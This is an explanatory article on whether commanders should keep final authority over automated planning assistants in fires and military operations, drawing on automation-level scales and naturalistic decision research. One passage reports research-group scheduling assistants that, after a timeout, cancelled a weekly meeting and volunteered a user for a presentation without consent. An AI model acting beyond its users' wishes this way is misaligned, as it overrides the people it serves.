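# Human final authority over execution decisions in time-critical automated planning systems

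## Planning assistants in emergency command and the decisions they leave to people

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A planning assistant is software that proposes, checks or repairs such a sequence for the person who must act on it. In a fire, a flood, a mass-casualty incident or a battle, this software can now propose a plan faster than a commander can work one out. Human final authority is the principle that a person should still have the final say over the machine. In aviation the principle is called human-centred automation, and engineers dispute it there too, because exercising that authority takes time and attention, which are scarce in an emergency.

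The example throughout is an invented fire. A warehouse is burning at night, and the wind is carrying the flames toward a four-storey block of flats with about eighty people inside. The fire is perhaps twelve minutes away. The incident commander, who directs the response and answers for its orders, has one engine at the scene. Her planning assistant shows a course of action, which is one candidate plan specific enough to order. The plan is to send two large engines from the east station and six rescuers from the central one, and to evacuate the flats by the north road.

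After the software proposes a plan, someone must choose it over the alternatives, which include keeping the residents indoors. Someone must then order it, and this is the execution decision, which turns the plan into action. Someone must also be able to stop it if the wind turns after the engines have left. Final authority is the power to approve, change or stop an action, so it covers choosing, ordering and stopping, but not proposing. The commander would still formally have final authority if the assistant drafted every plan that night, but if she only ever saw one plan, she could choose only from what the software showed her.

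### What a planner takes in and puts out

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) writes a planning problem as $\langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$. $F$ is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "engine 3 is at the east station", and a state is the list of facts that are true at a given moment. $A$ is the set of available actions, $I$ is the starting state, $G$ is the goal (the facts that must be true at the end), and $C$ gives each action a cost.

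An action consists of its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, a paper on an experimental assistant for fire chiefs, use the example of calling an ambulance to a site. The preconditions are that an ambulance is available at the hospital and that a road connects the hospital with the site. The effect is that the ambulance is at the site. In general the planner may use action $a$ in state $s$ only if every precondition of $a$ is on the list $s$, and the new state is

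$$s' = (s \setminus \text{dels}(a)) \cup \text{adds}(a),$$

that is, the old list without the facts that the action makes false and with those that it makes true.

The planner outputs a plan, which is an ordered sequence of actions. The plan is valid if carrying it out from $I$ ends in a state where the goal facts hold, and optimal if no valid plan has a lower total cost. For the warehouse fire, the goal might be "flats empty, fire out", and the cost might be measured in minutes.

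"Valid" and "optimal" are both relative to the model, in which any fact not listed as true counts as false. Suppose the evacuation action requires that the north road is not blocked, but a lorry has broken down across it and nobody has entered this in the model. The planner then sends eighty people up a blocked road, and by its own definitions the plan is valid and may be optimal. If the modeller never put a fact about blocked roads into $F$, nobody can enter the blockage.

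### The person who answers for the orders

*Command roles and responsibilities*, the National Fire Chiefs Council's guidance for UK fire services, describes the incident commander as the "nominated competent and responsible person". The commander can delegate some responsibilities but remains accountable for health and safety at the incident. A more senior officer who arrives later need not take over, since continuity may matter more than rank. Command passes by formal handover, and everyone in the command structure should be told.

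American practice is similar. *Incident Commander*, a training page from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, states that a single incident commander is solely responsible, within the limits of her authority, for setting the objectives and making sure that the work on the ground serves them. The federal workplace rule for emergencies involving hazardous substances, reproduced on the guidance page *Safety Aspects*, is more specific and requires all responders and their communications to go through the individual in charge.

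Having a single commander prevents conflicting orders. At the warehouse, one officer might send the residents up the north road while another brings the large engines down it. Each plan would be sensible on its own, but together they would put the residents and the engines in each other's way. A planning assistant that issued its own orders would create the same risk as a second officer, and nobody could hold it to account afterwards.

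The same American rule also limits the commander's power. As the trade magazine ISHN explains, she appoints a safety official who can override her and alter, suspend or end operations when conditions pose an imminent danger. Someone who cannot give orders can therefore still stop an operation. Crews may also depart from their orders on their own initiative. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London asked the fire chiefs to consider whether, and when, to discourage this, and NFCC's *Ineffective decision-making by non-command personnel* (2026) adds to the command guidance in response.

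### Ten levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for dividing work between a person and a computer comes from research on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a ten-level scale. Sheridan shortened the wording in 1992, and *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints the short version. Nearly all the argument about final authority concerns levels 3 to 7, and the table quotes the short wording for these.

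| Level | What the computer does | At the warehouse fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The commander works from a map and a radio |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The screen lists every workable mix of engines, crews and routes |
| 3 | "narrows the selection down to a few" | It shows three plans |
| 4 | "suggests one" | It shows the north-road plan alone |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Dispatch messages go out when she presses "approve" |
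| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | They go out after thirty seconds unless she presses "stop" |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans" | They go out at once and the screen tells her so |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | She learns of the dispatch if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the program selects that | She may or may not learn of it |
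| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | She has no part in it |

Inagaki places the limit of human final authority between level 5 (management by consent) and level 6 (management by exception). On this reading, a design at level 6 or above violates the principle that humans keep final authority.

Two aircraft systems show how much difference that one step can make. When two airliners are on course to collide, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system calls out an instruction such as "climb", and the pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. They may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong, and the system cannot move the controls. Inagaki puts it at level 4. The automatic ground-collision system on some combat aircraft is at level 6. It also starts with a warning, but if the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and pulls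 the aircraft up.

Level 6 is hard to classify because whether a veto counts as final authority depends on whether the commander could realistically have used it, which cannot be determined from the level alone. A commander who presses "stop" within the thirty-second veto window has made the final decision in every useful sense, but one who was on the radio for those thirty seconds has not, even though she had the same button.

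The scale also faces wider doubts. Its single ladder suggests that each step up in automation takes some control away from the human. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this and treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, aiming for high levels of both. One attempt at this would be an assistant that computes routes and sends messages unaided but lets the commander redraw any route and halt everything with one key. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they call the framework a model "of questionable predictive value". If they are right, a level adequately describes who does what but is a poor predictor of how well a crew will do with the system.

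### One system, several levels

A single number for a system's level of automation also leaves out how that level can differ between parts of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

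The assistant at the warehouse fire might work at a different level of automation for each task, so a single level for the whole system would be wrong for most of them. It collects wind readings and engine positions without asking and displays every change, which is level 7 for acquiring information. It turns this data into three forecasts of when the fire will reach the flats, each with a likelihood, and the middle forecast is twelve minutes. That is level 3 for analysis; a single forecast would be level 4. It offers one course of action, which is level 4 for selection. When the commander approves, it sends the dispatch messages to the stations, which is level 5, but the evacuation itself is at level 1 because firefighters have to knock on doors.

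Designers often lower the level of automation as the work moves from data toward action. In their fire chief's assistant, Grover and colleagues set information gathering at level 7, give the software less to do in selecting a decision, and leave execution entirely to people. Inagaki recounts that a committee of the US National Research Council similarly wanted acquisition and analysis in air traffic control to be highly automated, but left decisions, apart from certain aids, to human controllers.

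This arrangement leaves the last stages to the commander, but even with full power to approve or refuse, she is still deciding on what the earlier stages let through. If an airliner's engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until, for example, the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since it reached the speed at which the pilots must commit to flying. The designers delayed the alarm deliberately so that it would not sound at a bad moment for the pilots. Grover and colleagues are wary of such filtering in emergency command and argue that an assistant should not withhold information because the software has classed it as irrelevant. The airliner's rule is closer to their position than it seems, because it is fixed in advance and lasts only seconds.

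### Reasons for a human last word, and objections to it

The argument planning researchers make most often is that the software's knowledge is incomplete. In *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning*, Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016) point out that a complete model of the world is very hard to provide, so a plan from the software may miss its goal or do harm. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a model with $k$ preconditions or effects that may or may not be real stands for $2^k$ possible models, so ten such uncertainties give 1,024. A commander who has driven past a broken-down lorry can immediately rule out many of these models.

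Responsibility is a separate argument for human control, and it would hold even if the model were perfect. Vadlamudi and colleagues argue that a person who may have to answer for a plan and its results must keep control of it. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which is mainly about military systems, Cummings (2006) counts accountability among the ethical pitfalls to which decision-support software is especially prone, and wants interface designers to address it.

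To account for the commander's expertise, Grover and colleagues draw on naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide under pressure and with incomplete information. They conclude from it that the commander must stay in control and the software must adapt to her.

Keeping a human as final authority can also cause delay. The engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, observed that people need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for it, and that someone with enough attention to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the job without it. When an engine fails on the runway, the pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide whether to abort and start braking. Inagaki also reports a simulation comparing levels 5, 6 and 7 in an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, where a person or the automation has to shut off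 the coolant flow in a particular pipe. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time and level 7 the lightest mental load. Level 5, the only one of the three that keeps the human as final authority, was best on neither measure. The operators were simulated too, so the result depends on how accurate the assumptions about them are.

People also make mistakes that a simple mechanism would not. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground-proximity warning by applying maximum thrust, but they did not retract the speed brake they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brake automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the speed brake at once.

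The remaining objection is that the human may approve a plan without checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came. At the warehouse, the commander makes the first kind of error if she orders the evacuation by the north road although she saw the lorry there. She makes the second if she never asks about residents who cannot manage the stairs because the assistant raised no alert about them. Training alone does not remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and finds that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.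 A commander who approves every plan without checking it still has formal final authority, but her approval delays the evacuation by seconds without catching any mistakes.

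## How experienced commanders decide in under a minute, and what follows for machines

Whether the commander's approval is worth the delay depends partly on how she would have decided without the software. Research on how commanders decide began largely with interviews that the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues held with American fire officers in 1985. The US Army paid for the work because it wanted better ways to build automated decision aids.

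### The fireground study

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports on 26 officers with at least 12 years' experience and an average of 23. The researchers asked for incidents that had been unusual or hard to command, and the officers described 32 (29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak). The researchers expected officers under time pressure to compare only two options instead of a full set, which they considered a radical hypothesis.

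Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then laid it out on a timeline and went back over each decision point, a moment when the officer could have done something else. They asked what he had noticed, what he was trying to achieve, what other options he had and how long he took. Usually he could not name another option, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might try or suggested alternatives themselves. They counted the moment as a decision point if at least two options existed. This gave them 156 decision points, about five per incident.

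| How the officer reached the decision | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar pattern | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Chose from options that someone else supplied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applied a rule that a novice could have followed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

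Klein and colleagues call the familiar pattern a prototype. After hundreds of house fires, an officer no longer remembers most of them separately, and he sees the next one as a typical house fire with a usual layout and line of attack. In three of the 127 matches, the officer recalled one particular event. One officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered a billboard that had fallen from another roof, and ordered the crowd back.

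The officers made 122 of the 156 decisions in under a minute, many of them in less than thirty seconds. At 95 of the decision points, the fire was about to get out of control or someone's life was in danger. Even when officers compared options, they looked at only one or two considerations. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had partly burned away. He could use what was left of them or bring in a hand ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

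The fourth row of the table matters most for planning assistants. Choosing from options that someone else supplies is the usual task in laboratory experiments on decision making, and it is also the commander's task when her assistant shows her three plans. The officers never did this, so the study contains no evidence about how well experts do it. Nor does the study prove that they would have refused such options, since in 1985 they had no machine to supply any.

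In one of the cases, an officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back and sprayed it with water, which did not have the effect he expected. He backed off and tried again, then noticed that the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He attributed his order to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he reacted because the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they had in his earlier fires. An automated planner whose model placed the fire at the back of the house would have had no basis for ordering the retreat unless the model also included the expected effect of the water.

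The fire at the pumping station went very differently. In midwinter, with a wind chill of minus 40 degrees Fahrenheit, a tank ruptured at a rural complex that pumped oil and natural gas. The oil ignited and made a wall of flame over 50 feet high. The site had no water and very little foam. Fire companies came from six small towns, and at first nobody was clearly in command. None of the local officers had fought anything like it, and one said that "our heads were like stone". They argued for two days and took the third day off to plan. The fire took a week to contain, and the officers succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who knew fires of that size and saw at once what to do. At this fire, the officers compared options or constructed new ones at 12 of the 22 decision points, almost always in groups. Nine of the decisions took more than five minutes, longer than any decision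 at the other incidents.

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their method. The officers described their own thinking from memory, and four of the incidents were more than five years old. The interviewers had to infer much of the other information, including the time pressure. Because coding an incident took three to seven hours, the team did not formally check whether two coders would agree. Instead, members read and criticised each other's work. The decision times cover only the choice of an action and exclude the time spent sizing up the situation, which in many cases was the most important part of the decision. Some counts are also inconsistent. One table gives 132 decisions in under a minute, but the percentage in the text and the breakdown by type of decision both give 122.

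The interviewers probably did not lead the officers to the result, because they looked for deliberate comparison first and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. Still, Klein and colleagues present the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model they drew from them.

### The recognition-primed decision, step by step

The recognition-primed decision model describes, in five steps, how an expert recognises a situation as typical and takes the action that goes with it, without comparing options.

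1. The commander takes in cues such as the colour of the smoke, the type of building and the wind. Together with her goals and her understanding of what is causing what, they match a prototype.
2. The prototype gives her expectations about what will happen next. It also gives her a queue of actions, with the most typical one at the front.
3. She tests the first action by imagining her crew carrying it out in this particular place. This is mental simulation. If the situation is familiar and time is very short, she may skip it and act.
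4. If the action works in her imagination, she orders it. If it nearly works, she changes it. If it fails, she drops it and takes the next one in the queue.
5. She watches whether events meet her expectations. If they do not, she reconsiders what kind of situation she is in, as the officer did when the house went quiet.

During a rescue at a highway overpass, a commander considered several actions in this way and chose one less than a minute after he arrived. A semi-conscious woman had jumped and was hanging face down on the metal support of a road sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. When he imagined moving her into position, he saw that this would endanger her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He then considered another standard strap, but it had the same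 drawback, and he could not think of a simple way to adapt it. Finally, he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, and he ordered it because it has a single buckle and goes on easily from behind.

The belt was too big because manufacturers make these belts to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. The woman slipped through it and fell, but a ladder crew below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope around her wrists. He hadn't considered it because firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool. This is a weakness of deciding by recognition, because the expert simulates only the actions that come to mind. A planning assistant that searched the whole list of equipment might have found the rope.

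In a textbook analysis, the commander would have listed every piece of equipment, scored each one for safety and speed, and chosen the one with the highest total. Klein and colleagues think there is probably not enough time for this. In their model, she stops searching at the first action that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The advantage is that she always has an action she can order. At the warehouse fire, she might at once think of evacuating the flats by the north road, picture the residents walking up it, remember the broken-down lorry and switch to another route, all before looking at the screen.

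### Planning with a single course of action

Fire officers at the scene decide alone and in seconds, while military staffs plan in groups and often have hours. Military manuals tell staffs to develop several courses of action and compare them. Schmitt and Klein argue in *A Recognitional Planning Model* that staffs usually ignore this procedure because it slows them down and does not match how skilled planners work. In their alternative, the commander settles on one course of action while the staff is still analysing the mission. The staff then fills in the detail, looks for flaws and plays the plan through against the enemy's likely moves. If the plan holds up, they turn it into orders. They compare it with another plan only if a clearly better idea comes up.

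The US Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory tried this model at Fort Leavenworth in 2003 with an improvised brigade staff of retired and serving officers. After two days of training, the staff spent five days using it, first for a series of attacks and then for a stability operation. The participants estimated that it took at least 30 percent less time than the Army's standard process. They also felt that they tended to rush mission analysis to get to the plan.

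Swedish researchers have run the more careful comparison. The Swedish Army's older procedure had 21 steps before anyone wrote an order. It required the staff to describe at least two possible enemy actions and three fairly detailed courses of action for its own side, then score those three against a list of criteria (Thunholm, 2000, *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*). Thunholm, an army officer, thought that staffs spent too little time understanding the situation and too much on alternatives that could not capture how a battle unfolds. He developed a replacement, Planning Under Time-pressure, which builds on Schmitt and Klein's model but also takes account of research on human bias.

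*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises two experiments comparing the new method with the old one. Officers decided significantly faster with the new method, and the quality of their decisions was the same on average in the first experiment and higher in the second. Officers were also more confident with the new method, and they rated it at 5.1 for realistic conditions, compared with 2.7 for the old one. The presentation does not give the number of officers or the length of the rating scale, so the size of these effects is hard to judge. In a comparison of division-level planning groups, the new method was about 20 percent faster.

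Officers also varied widely in when they committed to a course of action, and 90 percent did so before the point the procedure prescribed. An assistant that showed its proposal only at that point would therefore reach most of them after they had decided.

*Development and Evaluation of an Intuitive Operations Planning Process* (Bruyn Martin, Bandali and colleagues, 2006) compared the Canadian Forces' standard process with one that develops a single course of action at a time, and found a similar gain. The single-option process was more efficient, produced better planning products and put less load on participants, but they trusted it less and thought it more likely to lead to errors, including serious ones. Both the measured advantage and the distrust are uncertain because the test had few planning teams and what they learned in the first scenario affected the second.

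Better planning does not necessarily lead to better results. In the wargame study *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams*, researchers gave each team 20 minutes to plan, filmed the planning, and then recorded the team's ratio of kills to losses in the game. The recognitional model described the teams' planning more accurately than the official process did, but the researchers found no strong link between how a team planned and how it performed.

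Together, these tests provide fairly good evidence that experienced staffs can save time and lose little by not comparing several plans. They provide much less evidence about inexperienced staffs. *The 7-Step Model*, a US Army monograph, defends the deliberate process on the grounds that future enemies will use unfamiliar tactics and that the Army promotes officers into new positions regardless of their experience. It recommends that junior leaders keep learning the deliberate process, although it also finds merit in the recognitional one.

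All of these studies compared people using one procedure with people using another, and none used software to propose plans. More recently, according to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector, the Swedish Defence Research Agency has adapted a language model to follow Thunholm's method and tested it in two studies with 71 participants in total. The studies showed that such models can support tactical planning but still have several limitations.

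### Two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition

Naturalistic decision making grew out of the fireground interviews, but the field gained momentum after a mistake by experts in 1988. The USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with some of the most advanced technology in the fleet, shot down an Iranian airliner, and the Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. In 1989 thirty researchers who studied decisions in natural settings met to look for common ground. *Decision Making in Action*, edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), sets out their approach.

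Daniel Kahneman came to the subject from the other side. He had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitive judgements went wrong. In 2009 he and Klein published the outcome of several years of trying to work out where they disagreed. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, found that they agreed on most of it, including two conditions that must hold before anyone can develop skilled intuition:

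- The environment must be regular enough to give valid cues, which means that things a person can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next.
- The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A house fire meets both conditions fairly well. Smoke and heat depend on what the fire is doing, and feedback is fast. If the water is hitting the seat of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. An officer with twenty years' service has seen this hundreds of times. Kahneman and Klein therefore rate firefighting as a fairly high-validity environment, and they would trust an experienced commander's sense of whether a building is stable far more than a trader's sense of where a share price is going.

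A rare industrial fire can meet the first condition and fail the second. The burning oil at the pumping station behaved regularly enough for the consultants to read it, but the local officers had never had the chance to learn how. Local command and years of service were therefore poor guides to who could judge the fire, and the consultants' intuition was the one to trust that week. If final authority is supposed to follow expertise, the consultants should have had it, or the commander should at least have had to hear them before deciding.

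In a novel disaster, nobody has had the chance to learn which cues to rely on. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire in which the heat protection on the building's supports turns out to be damaged. A commander may still have a strong feeling about how long the building will stand, based on other buildings that behaved differently. If the disaster is wholly new, it is uncertain whether valid cues even exist, since no one yet knows which observations predict anything.

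Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an intuition is right, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same, so the commander cannot judge hers by how sure she feels. They add that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. The commander at the warehouse may likewise read the fire very well but have little idea how long eighty people take to come down the stairs at night, because she has rarely seen it and nobody has told her afterwards how close her guesses were. On that question, a decent evacuation model might deserve more weight than her judgment.

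Research on prediction gives some support to this division of labour. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgement with simple formulas. The formulas were better in 63 studies, the experts were better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Formulas do best where cues are weak, because they apply those cues consistently, and where outcomes are so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention. Firefighting falls somewhere between these two conditions.

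These figures do not transfer directly to planning assistants, because a formula that predicts one outcome from a few variables is much simpler than a planner that searches for a sequence of actions. The human's weakness in a novel disaster does not automatically favour the machine either. According to Kahneman and Klein, a trustworthy algorithm needs the right variables, a measurable criterion, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change and make it obsolete. A novel disaster lacks similar cases by definition, and it is doubtful whether it meets the other requirements. Kahneman and Klein also hold that people must keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement, although they acknowledge that automation bias makes this difficult.

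### From how experts decide to who should have the last word

The research describes how experienced commanders decide quickly, by recognition. To conclude from this that they should have the last word over a planning assistant requires several more premises, some of which are much easier to accept than others.

The argument holds only if the commanders' decisions are good. Klein and colleagues say they studied how the officers decided, not whether they decided correctly, and they found errors of judgement in some cases. They also suspect that fire commanders tend to keep fighting a fire after they should have given it up. Later work in the field has usually relied on colleagues to identify experts. A fire captain counts as one if the others think the fire would have spread less with him in charge. Kahneman and Klein point out that someone can be better than his less experienced colleagues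 and still do worse than a model that makes the best use of the same information.

The person in command must also be an expert in the kind of incident she is facing. The officers in the study had at least 12 years of experience, but the officer at the warehouse may have three, and a principle that gives every incident commander final authority covers both. Krasuski argues that fireground command also needs methods other than naturalistic ones. At the pumping station, for example, the officers could not rely on recognition and had to reason their way through.

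It is also unclear whether an expert's skill carries over to reviewing a machine's proposals, and this seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Recognition normally leads a commander from cues at the scene to an action, but when she reviews a proposal, she starts with the action and has to work back to whether it fits. Mental simulation should help, because she can imagine carrying out the machine's plan just as she would her own. But an action drawn from her own experience comes with expectations about what should happen next, and the machine's proposal may not. Without those expectations, she is less likely to notice a warning sign, such as the house going quiet.

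The person with final authority may not have the cues needed to recognise a problem. At a fire in a plastics factory, a captain on the roof felt it turning spongy and reported that the fire was getting out of hand. The commander on the ground did not know that a much larger wing lay behind the part he could see, and he gave the report too little weight. The captain, who had recognised the danger but did not have authority over the decision, had to climb down and repeat the report face to face. Putting a human in charge of a machine likewise does not ensure that the decision draws on the experience of the person who recognises the problem.

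Finally, the argument for giving the commander the last word needs evidence that the planner does better with her approval than alone, or some other reason to require her approval. Neither the interviews nor the planning experiments compared the planner's performance with and without it. Accountability is another reason, but it would apply equally to a commander who decided by arithmetic, so naturalistic research doesn't support it.

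The evidence supports giving commanders the power to stop a plan more than it supports requiring them to choose one. The officer in the burning house knew that something was wrong before he knew what it was, and he could leave without having a better plan. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a situation is anomalous as a mark of genuine expertise. A commander with this ability may catch a bad plan even if she could not have improved it, but only if she is close enough to events to see the anomaly and the machine leaves her time to act on it.

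### What a machine should offer

Based on their interviews, Klein and colleagues hypothesized that commanders under time pressure will either ignore software aids that supply options or perform worse with them, but that aids that improve their grasp of the situation will help. They did not test this. The responses of the officers at Fort Leavenworth largely fit the hypothesis. The tools they asked for most were those that helped them picture the battlefield, and none of them mentioned needing a tool to generate or evaluate courses of action. Feigh and colleagues (2007) warn that an aid can also hinder operators if it conflicts with the way they work, which is consistent with the approach Grover and colleagues took with their fire chief's assistant.

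The hypothesis is probably too strong for today's planning assistants. In 1988 the researchers had in mind aids that followed decision theory and asked the user to compare several options, which a commander has no time to do. An assistant that shows one workable plan in a few seconds demands less of her, and she can test that plan by mental simulation as she would her own first idea. Whether this helps probably depends on how much she already knows. At a house fire, she already has a good plan in mind, and reading another may hinder her more than it helps. But the commander on the overpass would have benefited from someone suggesting the rope, and the officers at the pumping station made little progress until outsiders told them what to do.

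## Working out which decisions leave time for a human

An automated assistant would have had less than a minute to get a suggestion about the rope to the commander on the overpass before he ordered the belt. Waiting for a person to approve its plan would have used up some of that time. A designer can work out beforehand, with fairly simple arithmetic, which decisions leave enough time for approval.

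### The time budget of the warehouse fire

The time budget runs from when someone must decide to the last moment an order can still help. That moment comes before the harm does, because crews need time to carry out the order. Suppose the fire will reach the flats twelve minutes after the wind turns, and firefighters need seven minutes to knock on the doors and bring everyone down. Someone must then order the evacuation within five minutes of the wind turning, so the time budget is five minutes.

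Detecting the change, computing a plan and displaying it all use up part of the budget before the commander can begin to judge. Whatever remains after she has judged is slack:

$$\text{slack} = T_{\text{harm}} - (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{plan}} + t_{\text{display}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{execute}}).$$

The table works this out, with invented figures in minutes, for two decisions at the same fire.

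| | Evacuate the flats | Send the large engines |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the fire reaches the flats | 12 | 12 |
| Sensors confirm that the wind has turned | 1 | 1 |
| The assistant computes a plan | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The commander notices and reads it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crews carry it out | 7 | 9.5 |
| Left for her judgement | 3 | 0.5 |
| Her judgement | 1 | 1 |
| Slack | 2 | −0.5 |

She has time to approve the evacuation but not the engine dispatch. She can recall the engines by radio while they are on the road, but she can't easily send eighty people back to bed. A designer might therefore let the assistant dispatch the engines at once and leave the evacuation decision to her.

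The one minute for judgement is a guess. The fireground interviews cannot supply the figure, because none of those officers was reviewing a machine's plan. A designer should measure the time judgement takes with real commanders using the real display.

The twelve minutes are also uncertain, because they are only the middle one of the assistant's three forecasts. If the earliest forecast is nine minutes, the commander has no time to judge the evacuation, and even an instant "yes" would be only just in time. If the assistant gives that forecast a one-in-four chance, a design that waits a minute for her approval will order the evacuation too late in about a quarter of such fires. The average slack can hide this risk, so the probability that the slack is negative is more useful.

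When slack is negative, the designer can try to shorten one of the times in the table before giving the decision to the machine. A faster planner would save almost no time here, because planning takes half a minute and execution takes seven minutes. Placing crews closer to the flats would save more, and so would advance authorisation, where the commander permits a named action before the emergency. The time for the commander's judgement is the easiest to cut, but a commander given only a few seconds will probably approve the action without checking it.

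### Asking, waiting, acting and buying time

The commander may answer in ten seconds or, if she is busy on the radio, not at all, but the time budget uses one fixed response time for her. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) analyses what a machine should do while waiting for an answer that may not come.

Their analysis came out of a failure at the University of Southern California, where in 2000 about ten members of a research group had software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for them. In the first version, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided by itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran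 out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give.

Scerri and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps that pass a decision between the human and the software agent. $H(5)A$ means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then letting the agent decide. $\mathcal{D}$ stands for a step that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting. The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decisions are, how likely the human is to answer at each moment, and how much harm waiting and $\mathcal{D}$ steps each cause.

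In a slightly simplified form, the expected value of asking the human and then acting at time $T$ is

$$EU(T) = \int_0^T p(t)\,[q_H - W(t)]\,dt + S(T)\,[q_M - W(T)].$$

Here $q_H$ and $q_M$ are the quality of the human's and the machine's decisions, $W(t)$ is the total loss from waiting until $t$, $p(t)$ is the probability density of the human answering at $t$, and $S(T)$ is the probability that the human has not answered by $T$. The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the last term covers those in which the machine has to act.

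To find the best $T$, differentiate. The terms with $p(T)W(T)$ cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{dEU}{dT} = p(T)\,(q_H - q_M) - S(T)\,W'(T).$$

Waiting a little longer pays as long as this is positive. Dividing by $S(T)$ gives the condition

$$h(T)\,(q_H - q_M) > W'(T),$$

where $h(T) = p(T)/S(T)$ is the chance per minute of an answer, given that none has come yet. So the machine should keep waiting while the chance per minute of an answer, times the gain from a human decision over the machine's, exceeds the cost per minute of delay.

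Suppose the assistant at the warehouse has to choose a road for reserve engines. It has a default route, but the commander knows more about the roads. She answers at a rate of 0.5 a minute, so she takes two minutes on average. Her choice is worth 20 points more than the default on a scale of harm avoided. Because the fire is growing, delay does harm at a rate of $2t$ points a minute after $t$ minutes. The left side of the condition is $0.5 \times 20 = 10$, and the right side reaches 10 when $t = 5$, so the assistant should stop waiting at five minutes.

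By then she will have answered in about 92 percent of cases. Compared with acting at once, a five-minute limit gains 12.7 points on average, a one-minute limit 7.1 and no limit 12.0. With these numbers, cutting her off much too early is worse on average than never cutting her off. But with no limit, some cases go very badly, since a request still unanswered after ten minutes has already lost 100 points.

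### What changes the waiting time

With the same loss from delay, the stopping time is half the answer rate times the gain. The other invented cases below change one thing at a time.

| Case | Answer rate per minute | Gain from waiting for her | Stop waiting at |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 | 20 | 5 minutes |
| She is busy on the radio | 0.1 | 20 | 1 minute |
| The machine is nearly as good | 0.5 | 4 | 1 minute |
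| The machine is better | 0.5 | −5 | At once |
| She can cheaply reverse the action later | 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 minutes |
| Nobody can undo a mistake | 0.5 | 80 | 20 minutes |

The second case is a problem for anyone who wants the commander to have the final say. The busier she is, the sooner the machine should go ahead without her, but a busy moment may well be when she most needs to keep control. If she wants to keep the decision, the designer has to raise her answer rate, for example by letting her answer with one word over the radio.

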